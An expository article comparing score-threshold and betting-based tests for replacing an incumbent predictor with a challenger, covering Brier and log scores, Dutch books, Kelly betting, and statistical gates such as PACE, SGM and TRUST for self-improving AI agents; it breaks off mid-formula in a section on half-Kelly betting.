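# Betting and market tests for replacing one predictor with another, compared with score thresholds

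## The decision to replace a predictor, and two ways to make it

A predictor is any source of probabilities for open questions, such as a human forecaster, a statistical model, a language model or a committee. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), a review of how to grade such probabilities, notes that weather services, flood agencies, epidemiologists and banks use them routinely. An organisation that relies on one predictor will sooner or later come across another that may be better, and must then decide whether to switch. The predictor in use is the incumbent, the proposed replacement is the challenger, and the rule for choosing between them is the gate.

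The usual test for replacing a predictor scores its accuracy and a challenger's on the same events, and the challenger takes over if its score is better by more than a set threshold. Other tests use betting. One predictor's probabilities serve as prices, the other trades at those prices, and the decision depends on which predictor can make money from the other.

A small example shows how both kinds work. Over the long run, an event happens on 70% of days. The incumbent forecasts 60% every day and the challenger forecasts 70%. The challenger is exactly right, but the organisation does not know this, because it has only the two forecasts and a growing record of outcomes.

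### Scoring the two predictors

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster expects to do best by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation. Two strictly proper rules dominate practice. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, measured in nats, and higher is better. (Waghmare and Ziegel, like much of the recent literature, put a minus sign in front of the logarithm so that lower is better there too.)

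| | Incumbent (60%) | Challenger (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, event happens | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Brier score, event does not happen | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.220 | 0.210 |
| Log score, event happens | −0.511 | −0.357 |
| Log score, event does not happen | −0.916 | −1.204 |
| Expected log score | −0.632 | −0.611 |

The expected Brier score shows why the rule is proper. If the true frequency is f and the forecast is r, the expected score is f(1 − f) + (r − f)². The first term, here 0.21, comes from the event's unpredictability, and no forecast can reduce it. The second is the squared difference between the forecast and the true frequency, which is zero for the challenger and 0.01 for the incumbent. On the log score, the challenger leads by about 0.022 nats.

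Write pᵢ for the incumbent's probability on event i, qᵢ for the challenger's, yᵢ for the outcome, n for the number of events and m for the margin. With the Brier score, the score gate adopts the challenger when

(1/n) · Σᵢ [ (pᵢ − yᵢ)² − (qᵢ − yᵢ)² ] > m

This looks mechanical, but somebody has to choose the score, the questions, the margin and the amount of data before it gives an answer.

The choice of score matters most when both predictors are imperfect. A perfect forecaster gets the best long-run score under any proper rule, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Take an event that happens 5% of the time, one predictor at 0.1% and another at 12%. The Brier score ranks the 0.1% forecast higher because it is closer to 5%. The log score ranks the 12% forecast higher, by about 0.12 nats, because it heavily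 punishes a forecast that nearly rules out an event that then happens. If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, a wrong probability can also earn the same expected score as the right one. Simple accuracy, which rounds each forecast to yes or no, gives 70% to both predictors in the running example and so cannot separate them. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

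The choice of questions can also reverse a ranking. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 100 questions, half of them coin-flips and half about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the coin-flips averages a Brier score of 0.125. Another forecaster has no skill on the rare events but cuts its average on the coin-flips from 0.25 to 0.15, which gives it a clearly better overall score of about 0.10. An organisation that cares mainly about rare disasters would pick the wrong forecaster if it chose by these scores. Real question sets are lopsided too. About half of the 6,402 questions in the version of the ForecastBench benchmark that Paleka and colleagues examined came from a single database of armed conflicts.

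A required margin that sounds modest can be impossible to meet. In the running example, no challenger could meet a required Brier improvement of 0.02, because even a perfect one leads the incumbent by only 0.01. Many evaluators therefore replace the fixed margin with a statistical one and test whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain.

Confirming a small difference takes a lot of data. After 100 days, the challenger has the better Brier score only if the event has happened at least 66 times, and the chance that it has not is roughly one in six. The expected lead takes about 340 days to reach twice its standard error. These figures assume that the days are independent, but questions about the world often are not. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2024 that treats one result of the coming US presidential election as certain and answers hundreds of political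 and economic questions accordingly. If the guess is right, the forecaster may rank first, even though its answers amount to little more than one observation.

Checking the results repeatedly also makes false positives more likely. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated an evaluator who watches the scores arrive and may stop at any point. Common tests that should wrongly declare one forecaster superior 5% of the time did so up to 15% of the time, because each check is another chance for a lucky streak to pass the test's threshold.

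### From a probability to a price

Betting gates use an interpretation of probability that goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. A forecaster's probability is the price at which it will both buy and sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise (*The diachronic Bayesian*, 2023). The incumbent's 60% becomes a price of 60 cents. The forecaster must be willing to take either side, because one that only sold could protect itself by quoting high prices. Shafer's *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) makes it a rule that anyone may bet on either side at the forecaster's odds.

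The challenger can now bet when it disagrees with the incumbent. The ticket costs 60 cents, so its expected profit is zero under the incumbent's probability. Under the challenger's probability the ticket is worth 70 cents, so the challenger buys it. The challenger gains 40 cents if the event happens and loses 60 cents if it doesn't. If such events happen 70% of the time, it gains an average of 10 cents per ticket. If its forecast had been below 60%, it would have sold the ticket instead.

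Both sides can accept such a deal knowing its terms. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) describes it as a contract between a Forecaster and a Skeptic. Before the outcome is known, the Skeptic pays one dollar and names the payout for each possible outcome. A dollar spent on 60-cent tickets returns about 1.67 dollars if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At the incumbent's probability of 60%, the expected return is exactly one dollar, so someone who trusts the incumbent has no reason to refuse the bet. At the challenger's 70%, the expected return is about 1.17 dollars, so someone who trusts the challenger has a reason to offer it.

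A trader is any rule that bets against a predictor in this way, taking its probabilities as prices. Traders are a broader class than predictors. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, defines a trader as a sequence of strategies, one for each day, each of which takes the price history and returns a list of purchases and sales. One example in the paper compares the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. That trader doesn't have to estimate whether the statement is true, and it could not replace the predictor it bets against.

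A predictor can be used to trade only once someone adds a rule for how much to stake. The choice of rule matters because the same forecasts can make a profit under one rule and a loss under another.

### Three senses of "exploit"

To exploit a predictor is to make money against its prices, and writers on the subject mean at least three different things by it.

The weakest sense is expected profit. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) write it as the trader's position multiplied by the gap between the true probability and the price, minus the trader's loss from moving the price against itself. If the incumbent trades at its quoted price, that loss is zero and a buyer expects to make f − 0.60 dollars per ticket. But nobody observes f, and because the challenger loses on three days out of ten, a short record can easily show a loss even when the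 expected profit is positive.

Guaranteed profit is a much stronger condition, and checking for it requires no outcomes. Suppose the incumbent gave 60% to the event happening and 50% to it not happening. A trader could sell it both tickets for 1.10 dollars, pay out one dollar whatever happened, and keep 10 cents. A set of bets that profits whatever happens is called an arbitrage, or, from the forecaster's side, a Dutch book. Gu and colleagues give the general amount: buying or selling one share of every contract earns the difference between one dollar and the sum of the prices. This kind of exploitation depends on whether the predictor's probabilities are consistent and reveals little about their accuracy. The incumbent in the running example gives 60% and 40%, which sum to one, so there is no arbitrage against it even though it is wrong by ten points. A predictor that gives 70% and 31% is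 nearly right, but a trader can still make a certain profit of one cent from it.

The third sense is unbounded profit at bounded risk. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with a predictor that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day and a trader that buys one share a day. Until the statement is proved, the trader has only spent money, at most 50 cents a day. After that, it gains 50 cents a day forever. By their definition, the trader exploits the predictor if the possible values of its holdings, across all times and all worlds not yet ruled out at those times, are bounded below but not above.

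Buying one ticket a day from the incumbent at 60 cents does not meet this standard. The expected profit grows forever, but a long enough run of bad days could push the losses past any limit. A trader can avoid this by staking a small enough fraction of its capital each day. It can then never lose more than its first dollar, and if the event keeps happening on 70% of days, its capital grows past any limit. The betting game in *Defensive forecasting* has a similar rule. The bettor starts with one unit of capital, each round adds the stake multiplied by the outcome minus the forecast, and the bettor may not make a bet that could take the capital below zero. Shafer treats the size of that capital as a measure of evidence against the forecaster. A predictor that errs for a year and then corrects itself is safe from exploitation in this third sense, since the trader's winnings stop growing. No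 finite record can establish that a profit is unbounded, which is a problem for anyone who has to decide by a deadline.

### Which side has to win

A betting gate can use either of two rules, whatever definition of "exploit" it adopts. Under the first, an organisation adopts the challenger if the challenger can exploit the incumbent in bets priced at the incumbent's probabilities. Under the second, it adopts the challenger if the incumbent cannot exploit the challenger in bets priced at the challenger's probabilities. The same choice arises in a market where both predictors trade through a market maker, a mechanism that always quotes a price.

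In the running example, the directions agree. On average, the challenger earns 10 cents a ticket by buying at 60, and the incumbent would earn nothing by selling at 70. But this depends on the challenger being exactly right. The table keeps the two forecasts fixed, varies the true frequency, and uses expected profit as the test.

| True frequency | Challenger buys at 60 cents | Incumbent sells at 70 cents | Gate: challenger must profit | Gate: incumbent must fail to profit |
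|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −5 cents | +15 cents | keep incumbent | keep incumbent |
| 62% | +2 cents | +8 cents | adopt challenger | keep incumbent |
| 68% | +8 cents | +2 cents | adopt challenger | keep incumbent |
| 70% | +10 cents | 0 | adopt challenger | adopt challenger |
| 80% | +20 cents | −10 cents | adopt challenger | adopt challenger |

Whenever the true probability lies strictly between the two forecasts, each predictor can profit by betting against the other, and the gates give different results. A score gate that uses the Brier score with no margin switches at a true probability of 65%, so it picks the lower forecast at 62% and the higher one at 68%.

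The gates also differ in who picks the bets. A challenger that trades against the incumbent can decline to bet on any question it has no information about. If it has learned one subject well and predicts 50% on everything else, it can still profit against the incumbent on that subject. If the incumbent picks the bets instead, it can profit from all the 50% predictions. But if the incumbent fails to profit, the challenger could be sound, or the incumbent may just be unable to detect the challenger's errors.

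Two predictors with identical forecasts have nothing to trade, and two with slightly different forecasts may need years of outcomes before either shows a convincing profit. Until then, the decision depends on which predictor is required to show a profit, because the other is used by default. Recent forecasting contests show how easily such near-ties arise, though their results rest on scores and not on bets. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional human forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question in the summer of 2026, a difference that was far from significant (p = 0.935). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people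 with an exceptional forecasting record, although the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. If the humans were the incumbent, an organisation that required the AI systems to demonstrate a win would keep its human forecasters on either result, and one that required the humans to demonstrate a win would replace them.

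## Score gates in self-improving AI agents, and gates that bet on the score

Developers of self-improving AI agents face the replacement decision dozens or hundreds of times in a single run. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and a harness (the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model). In each round, a proposer, usually another language model, suggests a change to the harness. The current agent is the incumbent and the changed version is the challenger, and the gate determines which one starts the next round. Although these agents mostly solve problems rather than forecast events, they are relevant here because they show what happens when the same score gate is applied many times in a row, and because several of the newer gates for them use betting.

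### The greedy gate

Most self-improving agents use a greedy gate, which adopts any challenger that scores higher than the incumbent on a small set of held-out problems. This is a score gate with a margin of zero. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues that developers have put nearly all their effort into better proposers and left this rule unexamined.

The gate's first error is to adopt a change when the higher score is only noise. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a case from APPS, a collection of programming problems. The proposer suggested that, before stopping, the agent should consider whether its program would pass the first supplied example. On 40 validation problems, the challenger did better than the incumbent on four, worse on two and the same on 34. The average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the greedy gate adopted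 the change, but performance on separate test problems fell. A challenger that was exactly as good as the incumbent and differed from it on six problems would do better on at least four of them about a third of the time. Given one such challenger in each of 30 rounds, a greedy gate would adopt about ten.

The second error comes from reusing data. The gate uses the same validation problems in every round, and the proposer receives feedback from earlier rounds, so later challengers can overfit to those problems. According to ZayxShawn, a larger validation set only delays this, because the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of problems while the number of comparisons keeps growing. Fresh problems in every round would prevent the overfitting, but an agent rarely has a steady supply of labelled ones.

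ZayxShawn tested the greedy gate on small language models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) that solved school mathematics problems while a proposer edited their instructions. In one set of runs, the models' answers varied at random and no large improvement was available, yet the gate still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. On 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of these changes brought no gain. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy over the run, while the largest lost nothing.

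### How small losses add up

A gate that accepts challengers that are "not much worse" can gradually reduce a predictor's accuracy, even if every comparison is correct. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this risk in diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The US Food and Drug Administration had until then approved only fixed algorithms, but had proposed letting manufacturers update them under a protocol agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues considered a rule from drug trials, under which a challenger is acceptable if it loses no more than a margin ε on any measure and improves on at least one. Repeated approvals under such a rule can lead to a gradual decline, which drug researchers call "bio-creep".

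In their simulation, the two measures are sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and the margin is 5 points. Each challenger is 2.5 points worse than the incumbent on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures swap roles each round. Every challenger is acceptable, but any two in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points. After 200 rounds, a gate that compared each challenger with the current version let both measures fall from about 79% to about 72%. A gate that required each challenger to be acceptable against every version approved so far ended at about 78%.

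Comparing challengers only with the original version also gave about 78% in this simulation, but it failed in another where the quality of the proposals rose and then fell. By the time it fell, the original was a weak standard, and almost any challenger could pass. That gate approved about 43 versions and finished at 75%, while a gate that compared challengers with the current version finished at 80%. Bio-creep therefore depends on which challengers are proposed as well as on the gate.

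Feng and colleagues also addressed the problem that a long series of tests will eventually produce a false positive, even if each test rarely does. They used an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of rounds. In their simulations, the limit was 0.2 in any 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, and the gate gets that part back once the test drops out of the window. If the budget has to last forever, the gate never gets any of it back, and its tests become so strict that almost nothing can pass, which statisticians call "alpha-death". Feng and colleagues concluded that a fully automatic gate could not provide both indefinite error control and fast approval of good updates, and suggested that human experts could do a full review every couple of years.

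An error budget also depends on future data resembling past data. When Feng and colleagues let the relative merits of the versions change over time, their budgeted gate ended at about 63% on both measures, compared with 77% for keeping the first version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) states that this kind of error control holds only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution throughout.

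### Betting that the score rose

A betting gate requires stronger evidence than a higher average score. One example is the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), which Wu, Yin and colleagues proposed in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (October 2025) and have since revised. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after formally proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for systems whose quality can be measured only with noisy tests, so SGM accepts statistical evidence instead.

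The evaluator first freezes the challenger and then draws problems at random. Both versions attempt each problem, and X is the challenger's score minus the incumbent's, a number between −1 and 1. Because both face the same problem, its difficulty affects them equally. A bettor starts with one unit of wealth and stakes a fraction λ of it each time on X being positive. After n problems the wealth is

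W = (1 + λX₁) · (1 + λX₂) · … · (1 + λXₙ)

If the challenger is no better than the incumbent, X averages zero or less and the wealth does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so a large wealth is evidence that the challenger is better. The gate adopts the challenger once the wealth reaches 1/α. The evaluator can check the result after every problem without raising the error rate. Wu and colleagues average the wealth of several bettors who stake different fractions, so that the test does not depend on one value of λ.

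Here an outside bettor wagers on the difference between two scores. Neither predictor has to quote a price or trade, unlike in the bets where a challenger buys tickets at the incumbent's prices.

The simplest gate of this kind is ZayxShawn's PACE, which scores each answer as right or wrong and stakes half the wealth each time. A problem that only the challenger solves multiplies the wealth by 1.5, one that only the incumbent solves multiplies it by 0.5, and ties leave it unchanged. With α at 5%, the wealth must reach 20 for the gate to accept the challenger. Four wins and two losses, the record on which the greedy gate accepted the challenger in the APPS example, would give a wealth of about 1.27.

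ZayxShawn tested whether PACE would still accept a real improvement by planting a harmful instruction in the agent for the proposer to find and remove. In every run, PACE accepted the removal and no other change. The greedy gate accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no gain on fresh problems. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE here, because removing the instruction helped so much. When the available improvement was smaller, about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy gate gained all 18.

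PACE limits the error rate of each decision separately, so a run that tests 100 worthless challengers may be expected to adopt up to five. SGM instead sets a budget δ for the whole run and divides it among the attempts. One possible division gives attempt k the level

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

These levels add up to δ even if the run never ends, and a challenger that fails still uses up its share of δ. With δ at 5%, the first challenger needs a wealth of 40, the second 120 and the tenth 2,200. For a bettor who stakes half the wealth on right-or-wrong answers, that means 10, 12 and 19 wins in a row.

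The chance of a false adoption at attempt k is at most αₖ, so the chance of at least one false adoption in the whole run is at most the sum of these levels, which is δ. This holds even though each challenger depends on the results of earlier rounds. With at least 95% probability, every change SGM adopts is a real improvement on the chosen score, and the incumbent's true score never falls. Bio-creep cannot occur in such a run, because SGM does not adopt a challenger just for being "not much worse" than the incumbent.

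SGM handles data reuse by requiring a new random draw of problems after each challenger is frozen. The draw may come from a fixed pool and may include problems from earlier rounds, but then the guarantee covers only the average score on that pool. Wu and colleagues note that repeated feedback could raise the score on the pool without making the agent better on other problems.

#### What the error budget costs

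Wu and colleagues tested their gate on a task small enough for them to know every true score in advance. A program approximates 36 integrals by dividing each range into 8 to 64 intervals, and its score is the share of answers within a set error tolerance. Each proposal changes the number of intervals. The researchers simulated 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds at each of two tolerances. One gate adopted any challenger that did better on eight screening problems. Two others followed the screening with a betting test on up to 1,024 further problems, one using a fixed 5% level for each test and the other using SGM's budget for the whole run. The results below are for the looser tolerance, 10⁻³.

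| Gate | Trajectories with a non-improving change | Average final score | Average problem pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Betting test, 5% per test | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Betting test, SGM budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Under screening alone, every trajectory with an error included a change that lowered the true score. Even so, screening alone reached an average final score less than two points below that of SGM, which used about nine times as many evaluations. The betting test clearly removed the errors. The error budget for the whole run had no visible benefit, since testing each challenger at 5% also produced no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations. At the stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁴, screening alone made no errors and matched both betting gates' final score of 60.96%.

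In a second set of simulations, with artificial gains and losses, the budget did reduce errors, from between 3% and 4% of trajectories to about 0.2%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were adoptions of changes with no effect, and it also blocked real improvements. When the larger of the available gains was 0.10, SGM adopted an average of 0.32 improvements per trajectory, compared with 1.30 for the per-test gate. By the tenth attempt, SGM's test had a 4.6% chance of detecting a gain of that size within its limit of 512 observations. Even the most powerful test possible at that significance level and sample size would detect it only 14.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues also prove that if every attempt uses at most a fixed number of win-or-loss observations, a budget of this kind allows only finitely many adoptions, however long the run.

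Another experiment applied the procedure to an image classifier, using an ordinary fixed-sample test instead of betting. In 25,000 random draws, the first challenger alone was right 3,941 times and the incumbent alone 954 times, so the gate adopted the challenger. Accuracy on a separate set of images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second challenger had scored 0.43 points higher than its predecessor during development, so a greedy gate would have adopted it. In the confirmation test, it alone was right 401 times and the incumbent alone 405 times, so the gate kept the incumbent. Two decisions are too few to estimate the gate's error rate.

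### Allowing some bad replacements

TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, controls the proportion of bad replacements and tolerates a few of them. Let R be the number of changes the gate adopts in a run, and F the number of those that lower the true score by at least a tolerance ε. The false evolution rate is

FER = E[ F / max(R, 1) ]

and TRUST keeps it below a chosen limit q. In the main experiments, q is 30% and ε is 10 percentage points. The formal promise is therefore modest: on average, no more than 30% of adopted changes will cost 10 points or more.

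For each problem, TRUST converts the score difference D into Y = (1 + D)/2, so that a complete loss counts as 0, a tie as ½ and a complete win as 1. The wealth then grows or shrinks by the factor

1 + η · (Y − u)/u,  where u = (1 − ε)/2 + ζβ

Here η is the fraction staked, and u is the break-even point. The first part of u contains the loss tolerance ε. When ε is 10 points, that part equals 0.45, so a tie slightly increases the wealth. This makes it easier to adopt useful changes whose gains are too small to prove on 40 problems.

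The tolerance also makes bio-creep possible again. TRUST compares each challenger with the latest incumbent, so in a long series of nine-point losses, none would count as a failure. Wu and colleagues warn that rules with such a tolerance can accumulate losses, and Gao and colleagues' own lower bound on the final gain subtracts the losses that the tolerance allows.

The second part of u corrects for data reuse. ζ is the probability that the next problem has already appeared in an earlier round, and β is an allowance for how much reuse makes the challenger look better than it is. The default β of 0.01 corresponds to 2 points of score difference. When Gao and colleagues set β to zero in one of their test settings, 23.3% of the adopted changes failed to improve the test score, compared with 10% at the default and none at 0.03. The guarantee holds only if the true distortion is no larger than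 the allowance, and Gao and colleagues offer no way to estimate β from data.

In TRUST, the wealth required for adoption falls as adoptions accumulate, whereas in SGM it rises with every attempt. When TRUST's error budget is divided equally over 30 rounds, a challenger needs a wealth of 100 before the first adoption, 50 after one adoption and 20 after four. The requirement falls because FER is a proportion, so each adoption raises the absolute amount of error allowed. A language model also reads the history of the run and gives promising challengers a larger share of the budget, but it cannot increase the total. In the one setting where Gao and colleagues removed this step, the final score fell from 44.9% to 43.8%, a difference within the range of noise.

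The main experiments used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and three benchmarks: APPS, HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages) and DROP (reading comprehension with counting and arithmetic). Each run had 30 rounds, and each round used up to 40 validation problems from a pool of 200. The table gives averages over five runs, in percentage points, on 300 separate test problems. The drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier peak during a run.

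| Benchmark and model | Gain, greedy | Gain, PACE | Gain, TRUST | Drawdown, greedy | Drawdown, TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.87 | 10.15 | 11.58 | 4.96 | 0.02 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.66 | 26.42 | 27.72 | 4.01 | 0.00 |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.24 | 29.70 | 31.47 | 5.38 | 0.00 |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.15 | 13.22 | 17.22 | 3.37 | 0.00 |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.89 | 28.68 | 34.55 | 8.48 | 0.00 |
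| APPS, Qwen | 28.03 | 26.24 | 26.53 | 3.59 | 0.27 |

On average, 45.59% of the changes that the greedy gate adopted failed to improve the test score, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The average drawdown was 4.96 points with the greedy gate and 0.05 with TRUST. Final results differed much less. TRUST gained 24.8 points on average, the greedy gate 23.6 and PACE 22.4, and the greedy gate beat TRUST in two of the six settings. PACE adopted even fewer inferior changes than TRUST, about 1.1%, but missed more good ones. The starting harness contained deliberate weaknesses, so large improvements were available early. An agent without such obvious faults would offer fewer improvements for any of these gates to adopt.

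Gao and colleagues also tested two versions of SGM that used fixed-sample confidence bounds in place of the betting test. One adopted no changes, and the other adopted three across all its runs. By Wu and colleagues' formula for the less strict version, a challenger tested on 40 problems needs an average lead of about 32 points on the first attempt and 47 on the tenth. The results show that such bounds are too strict to be useful with so little data, but they don't show how SGM's betting test would have done.

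Two other frameworks deal with agents that influence their own evaluation. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents SEA, an architecture in which every change must pass a gate with a fixed error budget. One of its components extends SGM by correcting for the way each change alters the data that the agent produces. The statistical guarantees are only conjectured to hold in such a loop. Sengupta left this component out of the live coding tests because it was too slow, so the improvements in those tests (from 24 to 28 of 52 tasks solved with one model, and from 29 to 34 with another) are not evidence for the gate. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for reliable adoption and a validation rule that satisfies it. They find that the resources needed for verification and evaluation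 limit how far such an agent can improve. The SGM simulations, where a small gain became very hard to confirm by the tenth attempt, are consistent with this.

### When the score is a forecast score

All these experiments concern task scores, such as the share of correct answers or of programs that pass their tests. The same gates can work with forecasts, and the Brier score fits them directly because the difference between two Brier scores always lies between −1 and 1. With p for the incumbent's probability, q for the challenger's and y for the outcome, the difference is

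X = (p − y)² − (q − y)² = 2(q − p) · (y − (p + q)/2)

The last bracket is the profit on a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens, bought at a price halfway between the two forecasts. So a bet on the Brier score is also a bet on the event. In the running example, where the incumbent forecasts 60% and the challenger 70%, the bettor is in effect buying tickets at 65 cents, although neither predictor forecasts 65%.

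Evidence arrives much more slowly for forecasts than for programming problems, because a forecaster has to wait for events, while an agent can attempt another thousand problems whenever someone pays for the computing time. If the bettor stakes as much as the rules allow, wealth in the running example grows by about 0.56% a day. At that rate, it would reach PACE's requirement of 20 in roughly 540 days and SGM's first requirement of 40 in roughly 660.

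Reusing questions is also more dangerous, because a challenger built after a question has resolved may already contain the answer, and drawing the question again at random does not fix that. There is also no fixed pool that represents the coming year's questions. A challenger that is better only in unusual times may pass the gate during those times and then do worse than the incumbent it replaced.

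The log score needs an extra step, because one confident mistake can produce an unlimited loss. The evaluator can require all forecasts to lie between 0.1% and 99.9%, so that the difference between two predictors' scores never exceeds about 6.9 nats. Dividing the difference by 6.9 then brings it into the required range without changing its sign. Capping the largest differences instead is not safe, since Wu and colleagues point out that this can change which predictor has the better average.

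Betting gates improve the evidence that a chosen score rose, but they don't help to choose the score. Wu and colleagues write that they "cannot repair a misspecified objective", and ZayxShawn notes that PACE "cannot certify improvements the dev set cannot see". In the earlier example, an event happens 5% of the time, the incumbent forecasts 12% and the challenger forecasts 0.1%. Given enough data, a gate that bets on the Brier score will adopt the challenger, and one that bets on the log score will almost certainly keep the incumbent. Both decisions are statistically sound, and more outcomes would not settle which one the organisation should want.

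## A direct bet between two predictors

In a direct bet, the challenger itself trades at the incumbent's prices, unlike in the gates for self-improving agents. It starts with one dollar, and its final wealth depends on how much it stakes on each question. Under one staking rule, the result is exactly a comparison of log scores.

### Wealth at the incumbent's prices

In the running example (forecasts of 60% and 70%, and a true frequency of 70%), a challenger that put all its money into 60-cent tickets every day would maximise its expected wealth but would almost certainly be broke within two weeks. Kelly betting, which J. L. Kelly described in 1956, avoids this by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth under the bettor's own forecast.

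Let p be the price of a one-dollar ticket on the event, and 1 − p the price of a ticket against it. The challenger spends a share b of its money on the first ticket and the rest on the second. Its wealth is then multiplied by b/p if the event happens and by (1 − b)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. If the challenger's forecast is q, the expected logarithm of that factor is

q · ln(b/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − b)/(1 − p))

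This is largest when b equals q. A Kelly bettor therefore divides its money according to its own forecast, whatever the prices are. In the example, it spends 70 cents of each dollar on the event happening and 30 cents on the event not happening. Since one ticket of each kind together always pay a dollar, this is the same as keeping 75 cents in cash and betting 25 cents on the event happening. The dollar becomes about $1.17 if the event happens and 75 cents if it doesn't.

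Write pᵢ(yᵢ) for the probability that the incumbent gave to what actually happened on question i, and qᵢ(yᵢ) for the challenger's. After n questions, the challenger's wealth is

W = [q₁(y₁)/p₁(y₁)] · [q₂(y₂)/p₂(y₂)] · … · [qₙ(yₙ)/pₙ(yₙ)]

Statisticians call this product the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms gives

ln W = Σᵢ ln qᵢ(yᵢ) − Σᵢ ln pᵢ(yᵢ)

The right-hand side is the challenger's total log score minus the incumbent's. A one-nat lead turns the dollar into $2.72, and a one-nat deficit reduces it to 37 cents.

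*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) lists real forecasts for the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series, which the Washington Nationals won. The table shows Kelly bets based on forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, with the probabilities implied by betting odds as the prices.

| Game | FiveThirtyEight | Betting odds | Washington won? | FiveThirtyEight's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
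| 1 | 37.9% | 34.9% | yes | 1.09 |
| 2 | 41.0% | 37.7% | yes | 1.18 |
| 3 | 52.7% | 41.0% | no | 0.95 |
| 4 | 58.7% | 50.7% | no | 0.79 |
| 5 | 37.3% | 33.7% | no | 0.75 |
| 6 | 40.5% | 37.4% | yes | 0.81 |
| 7 | 48.5% | 43.1% | yes | 0.91 |

FiveThirtyEight would have lost nine cents of its dollar. A forecaster that gave 50% to every game would have turned its dollar into $1.91 at the same prices, which shows that seven games can establish little.

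### How much wealth is enough

If the incumbent's probabilities are correct, the challenger's average multiplier on a question is p · (q/p) + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p), which equals one whatever q is. The bet is therefore fair, and the challenger is unlikely to win much. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance that the challenger's wealth ever reaches 1/α to α. The betting gates for self-improving agents already use this limit.

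To see why, suppose the challenger stops betting as soon as it has 20 dollars. Stopping early cannot make a fair game favourable, so the challenger's average final wealth is still at most one dollar. If it reached 20 dollars more than 5% of the time, those runs alone would bring the average above one dollar.

In the running example, the logarithm of the challenger's wealth grows on average by its expected lead on the log score, about 0.0216 nats a question. To reach a wealth of 20, the challenger needs a lead of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, which takes about 139 questions at that rate. The actual number varies a lot, because the standard deviation of the lead after 139 questions is 2.4 nats, nearly as large as the expected lead.

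A gate that requires a wealth of 20 is therefore a score gate on the log score, but its margin applies to the total lead, while an ordinary score gate's margin applies to the average lead. To pass, the challenger needs an average lead of 0.030 nats per question after 100 questions, but only 0.003 after 1,000. A challenger that is only slightly better will therefore pass eventually, though it would never pass a gate with a fixed average margin.

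If the incumbent bets at the challenger's prices instead, each ratio is inverted and the incumbent's wealth is 1/W, so only one side can be ahead. Which side has to win still matters in close contests. If winning means reaching 20 dollars, the two betting gates disagree whenever the challenger's wealth is between 5 cents and 20 dollars, that is, whenever the two total log scores are within 3.0 nats of each other.

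### Betting half the money

Two predictors that each buy one ticket at a time can both expect a profit if the true probability lies between their forecasts. At full Kelly stakes, they cannot both increase their wealth, because a Kelly bettor treats its forecast as exactly right and stakes too much when it isn't.

A more cautious bettor keeps half its wealth in cash on each question and bets the other half at Kelly proportions. Its wealth is then multiplied by

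½ + ½ · (q/p) = ((p + q)/2) / p

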